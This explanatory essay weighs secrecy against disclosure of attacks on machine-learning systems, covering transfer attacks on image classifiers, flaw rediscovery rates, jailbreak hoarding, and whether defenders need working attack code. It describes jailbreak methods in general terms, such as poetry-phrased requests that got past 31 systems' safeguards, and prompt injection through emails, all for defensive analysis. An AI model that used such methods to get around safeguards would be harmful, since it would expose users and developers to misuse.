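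*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) explains why transferred attacks can work against hidden models. Keeping a model's weights secret rules out attacks that need them, and limiting each user's queries hampers attacks that work by trial and error. But a transferred attack needs neither the weights nor many queries, because the attacker contacts the target only once, to deliver the finished image. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, ordinary models misclassified 6 percent of images without an attack. The error rate rose to 77 percent on average when the attackers used other ordinary models as surrogates, with no access to the targets.

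### Hiding whether a model has a defence

The same experiments provide the most detailed evidence in favour of secrecy. Fenaux and colleagues asked whether a developer makes its model less secure merely by revealing that the model has a defence, without saying which one. Many developers already reveal this when they advertise their safety work.

They collected 181 working image classifiers, 92 undefended and 89 with a published defence. Eighteen served as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. They ran nine published attacks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand categories. The changes to each image were too small for a person to notice. The table gives the percentage of images that the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks.

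| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.3 |

On average, attackers did best when the surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended. Matching them in this way helped a lot against undefended targets and somewhat against defended ones. The surrogate didn't need the same defence as the target, and the strength of its defence mattered little. Two of the weakest attacks were exceptions on ImageNet, but in general an attacker can benefit from knowing whether the target has a defence.

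Fenaux and colleagues compared two games to measure how much an attacker gains from knowing whether a model is defended. In both, the defender chooses a defended or an undefended model, the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate, and the attacker's score is the error rate of the defender's model. In the first, a Nash game, neither side knows the other's choice when choosing, and either may choose at random with fixed odds. In the second, a Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The attacker's gain from openness is the difference between its scores in the two games.

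These are the error rates, in percent, for one of the strongest attacks, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| **Defended surrogate** | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the attacker sees the choice, the defender should pick a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41 percent. If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by occasionally using an undefended model, because an attacker who brings a defended surrogate does worse against it. The best odds are those that leave the attacker no better off with one surrogate than with the other. If q is the chance of an undefended model, this means

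58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q),

which gives a q of about 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07 percent. Secrecy therefore saves the defender 0.34 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, secrecy gave no benefit against the same attack. A defended surrogate worked slightly better against undefended models than against defended ones, so the defender had no reason to leave a model undefended. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. When Fenaux and colleagues also let the attacker choose the best available attack, as a real one would, secrecy was worth nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet, or about nine images in a test set of 5,000.

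These effects are small and depend on details of the set-up. The games use one defended surrogate for each collection. If the attacker uses the most robust surrogate instead, VNI-FGSM's error rate against defended ImageNet models changes by 0.36 points, slightly more than the benefit of secrecy in the example. Defending the model matters far more than secrecy. In the same example, a developer that openly defends its model has an error rate about 22 points lower than one that openly leaves it undefended.

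To earn the 0.34 points, the developer also has to follow a strange policy of running an undefended model about a fifth of the time. A developer that always defends its model gains nothing in these games by hiding that, because a sensible attacker will assume the model is defended.

Secrecy protects more against attackers who make wrong assumptions. Earlier researchers had usually tested transferred attacks with undefended surrogates only. An attacker who copied them would do worse against defended models than one who could choose any surrogate, by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. A developer that keeps its defence secret may benefit from some of that difference, but only until attackers think to try a defended surrogate, which they can do without being told.

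Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding whether a model has a defence helps the defender, and that disclosing even this much can weaken security. Their experiments support that for some attacks on image classifiers. They suspect that a developer with several defences could gain more by mixing them and hiding which one is in use, but they didn't test this. Publishing a defence in full might also weaken security more than admitting that it exists. They didn't test language models, so the results don't show how much a company gains by hiding how a jailbreak filter works.

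### Secrecy that buys time

Kerckhoffs faced a version of the argument that a temporary secret is good enough. Some officers held that a cipher only needed to resist the enemy for three or four hours, because wartime orders soon lose their importance. He replied that some messages matter for longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later message in the same key.

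The second reply applies to a hidden filter. The first attacker may need weeks to work out what it misses, but if he shares what he learned, the next one needs minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer replaces its filter every 30 days. If attackers take 20 days to work out each version, they have 10 days in every 30 to exploit it. If they take two days, they have 28. Secrecy buys useful time only if the developer changes the filter faster than attackers learn it, or uses the delay to build something better. (How long an individual flaw stays secret is a separate matter, because someone may stumble on it without understanding the design.)

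A developer can find out whether secrecy is an extra layer of protection or the only one by giving skilled testers everything except a replaceable key and asking them to break the system. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence which withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands attackers who know less, but that the reverse doesn't follow. If the defence holds up, the developer can still hide the details to delay attackers somewhat. If it fails, users are safe only until an attacker learns what the testers knew, and an attacker has no reason to tell the developer when that happens.

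### What secrecy costs outsiders

Customers, regulators and independent researchers usually can't run that test because they don't have the design. They can still try attacks and look at the system's output. If an attack works, they have shown that the system has a flaw, but they learn much less if every attack fails, because someone who knew the design might have broken the system quickly.

A vague claim makes this worse. Carlini and colleagues argue that a developer must state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because otherwise there may be no experiment that could prove the claim wrong. For example, "Our assistant resists prompt injection" may be impossible to disprove unless the company says which attackers it means. Hall and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who analyses a system without knowing the measures it was built to satisfy is likely to understand it very incompletely.

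Many companies also restrict the testing that remains possible. According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to study their flaws, and developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. Buyers who can't tell a strong safeguard from a weak one have little reason to pay more for the strong one, as the makers of better locks discovered. Companies reply that openness would give away trade secrets and discourage investment. Hall and colleagues answer that the security industry heard the same warning but became more open and doesn't seem to have suffered badly.

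A developer has options between publishing everything and asking for trust. It can publish the list of attacks its safeguard should withstand and keep the workings private. It can also show the design to outside auditors and promise in advance to publish their report, as software companies often do. The auditors can then attack the system with full knowledge of it, but everyone else still has to trust that the auditors were competent and that the company showed them the system it actually runs.

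## How long a secret flaw stays secret

A researcher who keeps quiet about a flaw is betting that nobody else will find it. Security researchers use "rediscovery" to mean a second, independent discovery of the same flaw. An attacker who rediscovers the flaw won't report it either, so he can exploit it while the people who could fix it still don't know about it.

Rescorla's argument for silence in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* depended on how often someone else independently finds the same flaw. Other researchers have since tried to measure this for ordinary software, but their figures are out of date because they come from a time when people searched for flaws without help from language models.

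### Three counts from ordinary software

Ozment's 2005 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, was an early answer to Rescorla. It counted how often Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder for the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the result as just under 8 percent in one place and 6.84 percent in another. Some of the finders may have worked together, which would make theirs a single discovery. The figure also doesn't measure the time between discoveries, so it can't be used to estimate how long a flaw is likely to stay secret.

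Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, studied more than 200 working attacks from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private group that keeps flaws secret for a living, which the report calls BUSBY. Each attack used a flaw that had no public fix when the group found it. Ablon and Bogart checked which of these flaws outsiders had later found and disclosed. If an organisation reviewed its stock once a year and threw out the flaws that had become public, it would throw out 5.76 percent in the median year. With a review every 90 days, it would throw out 0.87 percent each time. Over the whole 14 years, outsiders found about 40 percent.

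Herr and colleagues instead collected 2,679 flaws reported to software makers, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many at least two different parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws | Found again | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
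| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are revised from the paper's first version, in which Herr and colleagues relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels. Many of those labels came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw twice. Checking the records by hand lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each.

### Why the counts disagree

Herr and colleagues put the yearly rediscovery rate at between 10.8 and 21.9 percent and thought RAND's figure was too low. Part of the gap comes from differences in the flaws studied. BUSBY wanted flaws it could use in attacks, and its researchers may have looked in different places and used different methods from people who report flaws to software makers. Easier or less serious flaws also seem to attract more finders. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, told Herr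 and colleagues that 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws were found again, compared with 28.1 percent in the next tier down.

Both studies also miss states and criminals who find a flaw and keep it secret, the finders who matter most to critics of government stockpiles. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that RAND had counted only flaws that became public (The Intercept, 2017). Duplicate reports have the same gap, since criminals don't file them. Honest finders have little reason to file one once a fix is out, and companies don't always record the ones they get. Two parties found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

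Other errors make independent rediscovery look more common than it is. People sometimes submit one flaw under several names to collect more than one reward. They also look for flaws where others have found them. After a researcher publicised a serious flaw in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files, other people looked there too. Several of the Android duplicates are Stagefright flaws, so those separate discoveries weren't fully independent.

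The headline figures overstate the disagreement, because RAND's report also contains a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a flaw lasts an average of 6.9 years from the day BUSBY found it, but outsiders had found a quarter of the flaws within about a year and a half. At a steady 5.76 percent a year, finding a quarter would take nearly five years. The 6.9-year average comes from a model that assumes a constant rate of discovery, which implies that outsiders find about 13.5 percent of the remaining flaws each year, close to the overall rate in *Taking Stock*.

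The lower figure most likely has technical causes. It is a median over years that differed widely, and it covers some flaws whose status nobody could establish. The lifespan estimate used only the 127 attacks with good dates. Neither calculation is wrong, but someone who has just found a flaw and wants to know how long it will stay secret should probably use the lifespan estimate.

### From one year to three months or three years

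A finder rarely plans to wait exactly a year. If p is the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within a year, and that chance never changes, the chance of rediscovery within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t.

The table shows the results of applying this to RAND's annual rate and the Android rate, next to what the studies measured at about three months. All figures are percentages.

| | One year | 90 days, calculated | 90 days, measured | Three years, calculated |
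|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's stock | 5.76 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 16.3 |
| Android | 21.9 | 5.9 | 20.2 | 52.4 |

The calculation fails badly for Android. More than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, and over 90 percent within three months. Chrome shows the same pattern, with 9.5 percent of flaws found again after three months. Some flaws are probably easy to find, so several people find them at nearly the same time, while harder ones take longer. The count also leaves out anyone who finds a flaw after the maker publishes a fix. The three-year figure of 52.4 percent is therefore little more than an arithmetic exercise. The measured curve had almost levelled off after six months, at 21.6 percent, but nobody can say how much of the levelling off is due to a shortage of finders rather than a shortage of reports.

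RAND's 90-day figure errs in the opposite direction. In many short periods outsiders found none of BUSBY's flaws, which pulls the median towards zero.

Keeping a newly found flaw secret for a short time is less safe than an annual rediscovery rate suggests. If the flaw is easy to find, most of the danger may come in the first weeks.

Small rates of rediscovery also add up for anyone who keeps many flaws secret. If a company or an agency holds 50 flaws, each with an independent 5.76 percent chance of rediscovery in a year, the chance that outsiders find at least one within the year is about 95 percent. Some secrets also get out without being rediscovered. Herr and colleagues point to the Shadow Brokers, who published attack tools from the US National Security Agency. The WannaCry worm relied on one of the agency's flaws that had become public.

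### What changed in 2026

A flaw that has gone unnoticed for years may not stay secret if the tools for finding flaws suddenly improve. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (2026) describes a flaw called Copy Fail, which affected nearly every version of Linux since 2017. The research team Xint Code found it with an AI scan that took about an hour.

The same article reports that in April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, told an online shop about a flaw that let customers complete a purchase without paying. The shop replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A staff member who sorts such reports said that after someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, a wave of nearly identical reports follows within days. Anand asks how many people find a flaw like this and say nothing, given that ten honest people had reported this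 one before him.

The other case is Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that Hyunwoo Kim disclosed about a week after Copy Fail. Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to withhold the details for five days while they prepared fixes. According to The Decoder, third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours. No distributor had a fix ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

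These cases show that a secret can now be very short-lived, but they don't show how often flaws are rediscovered. Even Anand's eleven reports have a precedent, since one flaw in *Taking Stock* had 11 duplicates, or twelve reports in all. People are also more likely to hear about flaws that many others have found, because each disappointed finder may talk about being beaten to the report, while the sole finder of an obscure flaw has no such story. A count like Herr and colleagues' would include Anand's flaw only once, as a rediscovered flaw, along with all the flaws that nobody found again.

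The Linux case is harder to interpret. The third parties found the same class of flaw, which is a looser match than the same flaw, and the patches Kim had already submitted in public may have helped them see where to look. That possible help matters when estimating rediscovery, although it made no difference to users how the third parties found the flaw.

Two organisations that report many flaws think the rate of rediscovery has risen. In November 2026, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, Anthropic wrote that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as AI models improved. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, also wrote that language models had made it more likely that several parties would find the same flaw. Both were explaining why they would give software makers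 less time to fix flaws before publishing them.

Anthropic is well placed to notice duplicates, and it reasons plausibly that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. But ITPro quotes no figure from either organisation, so there is no rate to compare with RAND's 5.76 percent or Android's 21.9 percent. The article does cite the company VulnCheck, which put the number of flaws found in 2026 at 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. More searching should produce more duplicate discoveries if everyone is searching the same code for the same kinds of mistake. But if software contains enough flaws, the extra searchers may mostly find different ones.

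### Do flaws in AI models stay secret for longer?

All of this evidence concerns flaws in ordinary software. There are good reasons to expect flaws in AI models to be found again at least as often.

One is that searching takes little skill or money. Looking for a flaw in a browser requires programming skill, but anyone with an account can try one wording after another on a chatbot. The Indian Express reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 getting six models to produce harmful answers. A program can also write and test the wordings. Two people who give similar programs the same goal may well end up with similar jailbreaks, as the users of AI tools seem to have done with the shop.

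Developers also train their models in much the same way. The Indian Express describes how researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing their requests as poetry. Someone testing any one of those systems could have discovered that verse works and then tried it on the others, whereas finding a browser flaw usually requires studying that browser. More people could therefore find a flaw if it transfers between models.

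The main reason to expect rediscovery less often in AI models is that models change. A weakness in one version may disappear in the next before a second person finds it. Ablon and Bogart found that programmers sometimes removed one of BUSBY's flaws by accident, while rewriting ordinary software for other reasons. Developers that retrain a model may do this more often. At a constant rediscovery rate of 21.9 percent a year, a flaw that lasts 90 days has about a 6 percent chance of being rediscovered, against 52 percent for one that lasts three years. The Android figures are a reason not to rely on this too much, since so many second finders came in the first month.

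Retraining an open-weight model doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. The flaws in those copies resemble what Ablon and Bogart call "immortal" flaws, which are flaws in software that its maker no longer updates. Attackers can use them against anyone still running an old copy, and other people have years to find them.

The comparison also depends on what counts as the same flaw. Software makers can usually trace two reports to one mistake in the code, but a jailbreak often has no such mistake behind it. If a researcher gets past the safeguards with a poem, probably nobody will ever write that poem again, but someone else is much more likely to discover that verse works. She should therefore consider whether others will find the general weakness, since an attacker who does can write his own poem.

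A low rate of rediscovery can be a bad sign. Ablon and Bogart note that outsiders may seldom find the same flaws as a private group either because the flaws are very hard to find or because there are so many of them. If there are many, an attacker who misses one will find another, and fixing any single flaw makes users only a little safer. Jailbreaks look more like the second case, at least for now, so keeping one wording secret may protect hardly anybody, even if no one else discovers it.

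### People who hoard jailbreaks

The Indian Express reports that some people who discover a new jailbreak keep it secret so that they can use it before AI companies fix it. The article gives no source for this and no estimate of how many people do it. The claim is plausible because BUSBY's business shows that people will keep flaws in ordinary software secret for years when the flaws are worth more to them unfixed.

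Hoarding makes it very hard to estimate how many people know about a flaw. A developer that has received one report of a jailbreak can't tell whether the sender is the only person who knows about it or the only one willing to report it. Hoarders are also the least likely to appear in any future count of duplicate reports, so a low count wouldn't show that honest finders can safely stay silent.

Using a hoarded jailbreak on a company's servers may reveal it, however, because companies monitor how people use their models there. Anthropic discovered through such monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Each use gives the company another chance to notice the jailbreak, although a careful attacker who uses it rarely may avoid notice for a long time. People who attack an open-weight model on their own computers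 don't run this risk. They also have less reason to hide a jailbreak from the developer, because the developer can't fix the copy they already have.

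## What defenders do with a working attack

A finder who decides against secrecy still has to choose between describing her attack and handing over code that works. Many security researchers argue that defenders need the code. Their argument runs like this:

- Defenders can't measure a defence against an attack, train a model to resist it or write rules that detect it unless they can reproduce the attack.
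- A description isn't enough to reproduce it.
- So whoever finds an attack should share working code.

The conclusion needs more support than that. Attackers may gain more from the code than defenders do, and "share" could mean anything from emailing it to the developer to posting it on a public website. But if defenders can manage without the code, the argument fails however those questions are answered. Defenders use working attacks for four main tasks.

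| Task | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Checking exposure | The attack and the defender's own system | Whether the attack succeeds, and how often |
| Measuring defences | One standard attack and many defended models | A comparable score for each model |
| Training | Inputs the attack produces, each with the correct response | A model that resists similar inputs |
| Detection | The attack's code, or many examples of its output | A rule or model that flags the attack |

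### Checking one's own system

A company can often tell whether its ordinary software has a flaw by checking which version is installed. That works badly for models that organisations have adapted to their own users, so the CSET policy brief *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) recommends giving priority to proof-of-concept exploits, or working attacks. A phone that learns its owner's face may accept a deceptive image that has no effect on another phone, even if both started with the same model. A program that learns what normal activity looks like on one company's network may have a blind spot that exists only there.

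A security team with a working exploit can test it on its own version of the model. But Lohn and Hoffman found that exploits at the time were brittle. A pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher might hide it from an image-recognition system, but this fails if a single frame from the wrong angle reveals the launcher. They concluded that supplying exploits was less risky for machine learning than for traditional software, since attackers could do less with them.

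An unreliable exploit is also a poor test. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack succeeds in 5 percent of attempts on a system that has the flaw, and that the attempts are independent. A team that tries it ten times will see ten failures about 60 percent of the time and may wrongly conclude that the system is safe. It would need 59 failures in a row to bring the chance of that mistake below 5 percent. The team can work this out only if the finder has reported how often the attack succeeds and on what kind of system, so a documented reference implementation is more useful here than a rough script.

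The claim about low risk is also weaker now. Lohn and Hoffman were writing in March 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and many later attacks on language models are pieces of text that anyone can paste in. Making an attack more reliable makes it more useful both for testing and for doing harm. Only the recommendation's point about adapted models still holds, and it applies to some systems much more than others. A company that serves the same model to all its customers can run the test once for everybody, but if thousands of businesses have each retrained an open-weight model, each has to run its own test.

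### Putting defences on one scale

Researchers who invent a defence usually test it themselves and choose which attacks to use. For image classifiers, they can take these from free toolkits such as CleverHans and Foolbox, which collect code for the best-known attacks so researchers don't have to rebuild each one from its paper. The test measures the model's robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter each image slightly.

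Researchers who had the toolkits still overrated their defences. Croce and Hein (2020) gave two reasons in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Most papers relied on a single attack, which alters an image in small steps to make the model misclassify it, or on weaker versions of that attack. Testers also had to choose the step size, and a poor choice made a weak model look strong.

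Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no adjustment. The attacks run in turn, and AutoAttack counts a success if any of them fools the model. Croce and Hein used it to retest published defences from leading conferences, with the original models where they could get them. Of 49 models that always give the same answer to the same image, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Nine models that use random numbers also did worse than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

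Some of the defences barely worked. One model, with a reported robust accuracy of 64.25 percent on handwritten digits, scored zero. Another, with a reported 31.4 percent on small photographs, scored 89.48 percent under one of the four attacks and zero under another. Several defences presented as the best available were clearly weaker than a method from 2018.

This is good evidence for standard attack code, but the inventors of those defences already had working attacks and used them badly. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the written testing guide by Carlini and colleagues could end up with a misleading result. Shared code with fixed settings did better than written advice. The rerun also depended on researchers sharing their defences. Some didn't reply to Croce and Hein or couldn't supply a model, so their defences went untested.

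Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, since a defence that withstands one fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attack designed for it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, with that limit in mind. They run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, invite others to try stronger attacks, and list the lowest result in a separate column. They exclude some kinds of defence, such as models that make random choices, because these often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

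In April 2026, the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, classified 73.71 percent of images correctly under attack. The rules let an attacker change each colour value by about 3 percent of its range. An ordinary undefended model classifies 94.78 percent of unaltered images correctly and none after the attack. The best listed models from 2018, 2020 and 2023 scored 44.04, 65.87 and 71.07 percent. The top model dates from 2024, and no entry is newer. Four published defences score below 2 percent. On a harder collection of images, the best model in RobustBench reaches only 42.66 percent.

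The leaderboard can't show that shared attack code caused this progress. The better models are often larger and trained on millions of artificial images, and researchers might have tried both anyway. But the common test made it much easier to see which ideas worked. The collection of defended models also helps people who build new tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents an automated testing tool and tries it on ten of these models.

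But a standard score is easy to misread. The second model on the CIFAR-10 list scores 75.28 percent against AutoAttack, which would put it first if only that attack counted, but another attack lowers its score to 73.10 percent. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) still calls it the most robust model and quotes the higher figure. Bunzel also measures how much accuracy defended models lose on unaltered images, which no attack can reveal. Bunzel matched 96 of the 98 defended models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking with undefended models of the same or a similar design. On average, those 96 were 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered images than their undefended counterparts. A company choosing a model needs to know this loss of accuracy as well as the model's robustness.

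### Training on the attack

In adversarial training, the developer uses the attack to make the model stronger. The attack alters an image until the model gets it wrong, and the developer then trains the model to give the altered image its correct label. The images that fool the model change as it learns, so the developer has to repeat this throughout training. This requires a working attack, and a fixed set of old examples is a poor substitute. When Croce and Hein published their results, the most robust image classifiers all used some form of this method.

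Language-model researchers have built similar tools. *HarmBench* (2024) used the same test to compare 18 attack methods and 33 language models, then used automated attacks to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The trained model resisted one well-known attack better than any earlier defence. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes this combination of testing and training as especially valuable because researchers can develop attacks and defences together under controlled conditions.

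Developers can also train on inputs that others have collected. *JailbreakBench* (2024) archives jailbreak inputs so that other researchers can reproduce results. Each record includes the model's response, the attack's settings and success rate, and the number of attempts, which is most of what a reference implementation should document. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) says that jailbreak researchers have generally hesitated to publish such inputs for fear of misuse, but argues that the inputs are worth having because they can serve as initial training data.

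Developers need working attack code less for training than people who argue for it assume. A developer with a thousand successful inputs can begin training without the program that generated them. The developer needs the program later, to test whether the new model resists fresh inputs of the same kind or has only learned to refuse those thousand.

### Grover

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) make the most ambitious case for building an attack in order to defend against it. They expected propagandists to start using language models, so they built one first, called Grover, to learn how to detect its writing. Given a headline, Grover writes a matching news article, and it can invent the author's name. When it rewrote articles from propaganda websites, readers' average rating of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

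Zellers and colleagues then trained several models to tell Grover's articles from human ones. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested it on thousands of new ones. Some detectors were versions of Grover itself, and others were built from other language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT. The table shows how often they were right about articles by the largest Grover.

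| Detector | Size (parameters) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, large | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, medium | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2, medium | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, large | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover, small | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2, small | 124 million | 67.7% |
| BERT, small | 110 million | 67.2% |
| Guessing | | 50.0% |

Zellers and colleagues reported 92 percent accuracy for Grover against 73 percent for the best existing detectors, and concluded that the best defence against Grover is Grover. The table supports a more modest claim, because the best Grover detector was about four times as large as any non-Grover detector. Between models of equal size, Grover beat GPT-2 by 9.4 points at the medium size and 3.6 at the small one, while going from the medium to the large Grover added 12.1. A generator does seem to be good at recognising its own writing, but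 much of the difference came from size. Grover's training on news may have helped too, though BERT also had extra training on news and still did worse.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" attributes Grover's success as a detector to how language models pick words. A model gives every possible next word a probability and then draws one. If it may draw any word, its text drifts further from human writing as the article gets longer. Developers therefore often filter out the least likely words, but the absence of those words is also detectable. If the filter keeps only the words that make up the top 96 percent of the probability, filtered text never goes outside that range, while a human passage of 100 words has only about a 1.7 percent chance (0.96^100) of staying inside it. A detector built from Grover can estimate the cut-off well. BERT estimates the probabilities differently and has more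 trouble detecting that the unlikely words are missing.

Filtering could still make Grover's output harder to detect. Detectors had the most trouble when the filter kept between 94 and 98 percent, which limited the drift without leaving too obvious a gap. The table gives each detector's accuracy at the filter setting that was hardest for it, so the figures already allow for a propagandist who chooses the setting well. He could also generate many articles and keep only those most likely to escape detection, but Zellers and colleagues found that this worked poorly for very long texts.

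Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether defenders need the attack. A real defender would seldom have 5,000 articles from one propagandist. With only a few examples from the large Grover, a detector was right about half the time, no better than guessing. When Zellers and colleagues made up the shortfall with articles from the medium Grover, accuracy rose to around 78 percent. Even an inferior copy of the attacker's tool was very useful because it could write training articles for the detector, which a description of Grover could not have provided.

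Publishing thousands of Grover's articles instead of the model would have given defenders part of this benefit. They could have trained one of the rival detectors to about 70 percent accuracy, but to do better with the models in the table, they needed Grover's weights.

Zellers and colleagues argued for releasing Grover because keeping it private would leave defenders with little recourse. They also thought secrecy would protect few people, since an adversary could gather the data for $10,000 and train the largest version for $25,000. Like OpenAI, which was then releasing GPT-2 in stages, they chose a middle course, sharing the larger weights only with researchers for several months before making them public.

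The project page *Grover* (2019) warns that the model is "not a panacea", that it might do worse in practice, and that mistakes in either direction have serious consequences. A detector that wrongly flags real journalism also does harm. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites later work in which neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake product reviews.

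Grover was a tool for misusing AI, not a flaw in an AI system. Detection was one of the few defences against it, whereas a developer can often change a flawed model, so the case is weaker evidence about jailbreaks or prompt injection. The comparison works best for programs that produce jailbreaks automatically, because they, like Grover, can write thousands of examples that a defender can use to train a filter. It works much less well for a single jailbreak found by hand, because there is no generator to share.

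### Detection rules from published code

In a 2026 SC Media column, *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee argues for publishing working attacks on ordinary software. He says attackers with plenty of resources will write their own code for any flaw worth exploiting, so withholding working code mainly deprives defenders, who need it to test whether their detection works and to see how an attack behaves under real conditions.

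McKee's newest point is that AI lets defenders turn published attack code into detection rules faster. Security products look for known attacks using rules that describe telltale patterns in network traffic or a computer's records. Someone used to have to study the attack code and write each rule by hand. Now a security company can give the code to an AI model, which works out what the attack does and proposes a rule, sometimes within seconds. The company still has to check that the rule catches the attack, which working code helps with, and that ordinary traffic doesn't trigger it.

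McKee is director of vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, which sells security software and services. Companies like Rapid7 can turn published attack code into better products at little cost, so they benefit from openness whether or not everyone else does. His argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want evidence, and the column contains few measurements.

Its opening example supports the other side. In December 2025, attackers used public code for React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites, against more than 50 organisations within hours. Even if defenders can now write rules in seconds, those rules either didn't exist in time or weren't running on the systems that were attacked. McKee acknowledges that published code helps unskilled attackers and that reckless disclosure does harm, and he calls for a middle ground.

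His point about rules also applies less easily to AI systems. An attack on a web server usually has to contain certain technical features that a rule can detect. A jailbreak written in plain English can still work after an attacker changes nearly every word. A filter for jailbreaks has to recognise the intent behind a request, so its developer needs many varied examples more than one piece of code.

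### When a description is enough

AutoAttack's results suggest that even good researchers write poor tests when they have to build them from written advice. This supports the claim that descriptions are not enough, at least for measurement, where small differences in settings change the result.

Defenders of language models are becoming less dependent on attack code from the person who found the attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn papers on 30 jailbreak methods into running code, and on average the rebuilt attacks succeeded almost exactly as often as the papers had reported. Results for individual attacks could have been further off in either direction, and a research paper gives more detail than a typical warning. Still, a defender with a full technical paper may no longer need the finder's code. Attackers can read the same papers, so withholding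 the code also protects less than it did.

If a company announces only that its assistant sometimes obeys instructions in emails, nobody can use that warning to calculate a success rate or train a filter. The warning is still valuable because other developers learn to look for the flaw in their own products, but they have to find an attack before they can test a fix.

### Public code or access for defenders

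None of this shows that defenders need the code to be public. The argument for openness had the same weakness in the earlier debate over text generators. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2 because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team later published its model in full and at once, he acknowledged dangers but said they were a reason for openness, since researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse. That reason supports giving researchers the tools, which Grover's developers did by email for several months without giving them to everybody.

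Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could circulate some tools only among scientists, or put extra work into defensive tools and publish those first. How well this would serve defenders depends on the task:

- **Training** needs the fewest people. The developer of a model on its own servers can retrain it with an attack that nobody else has seen.
- **Detection rules** come mostly from security companies, which a finder could supply privately. Small companies and organisations that write their own rules would be easy to overlook.
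- **Measurement** benefits most from public code. RobustBench's maintainers already run the tests themselves, so they could in principle keep an attack private and publish only the scores. But inventors of defences would then have no way to try the test during their work, and outsiders couldn't check whether the attack was any good.
- **Checking exposure** may involve anyone who runs an adapted model. Lohn and Hoffman want disclosure to inform these users and their security teams, not just vendors, because users often have to decide what risk to accept.

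Public attack code for measurement also tends to be the least dangerous kind. AutoAttack runs on research models that anyone can download, and hiding its methods would achieve little because other papers already describe them. A working email that steals correspondence from a live product could do far more harm on the day it appears, and the product's developer needs it most.

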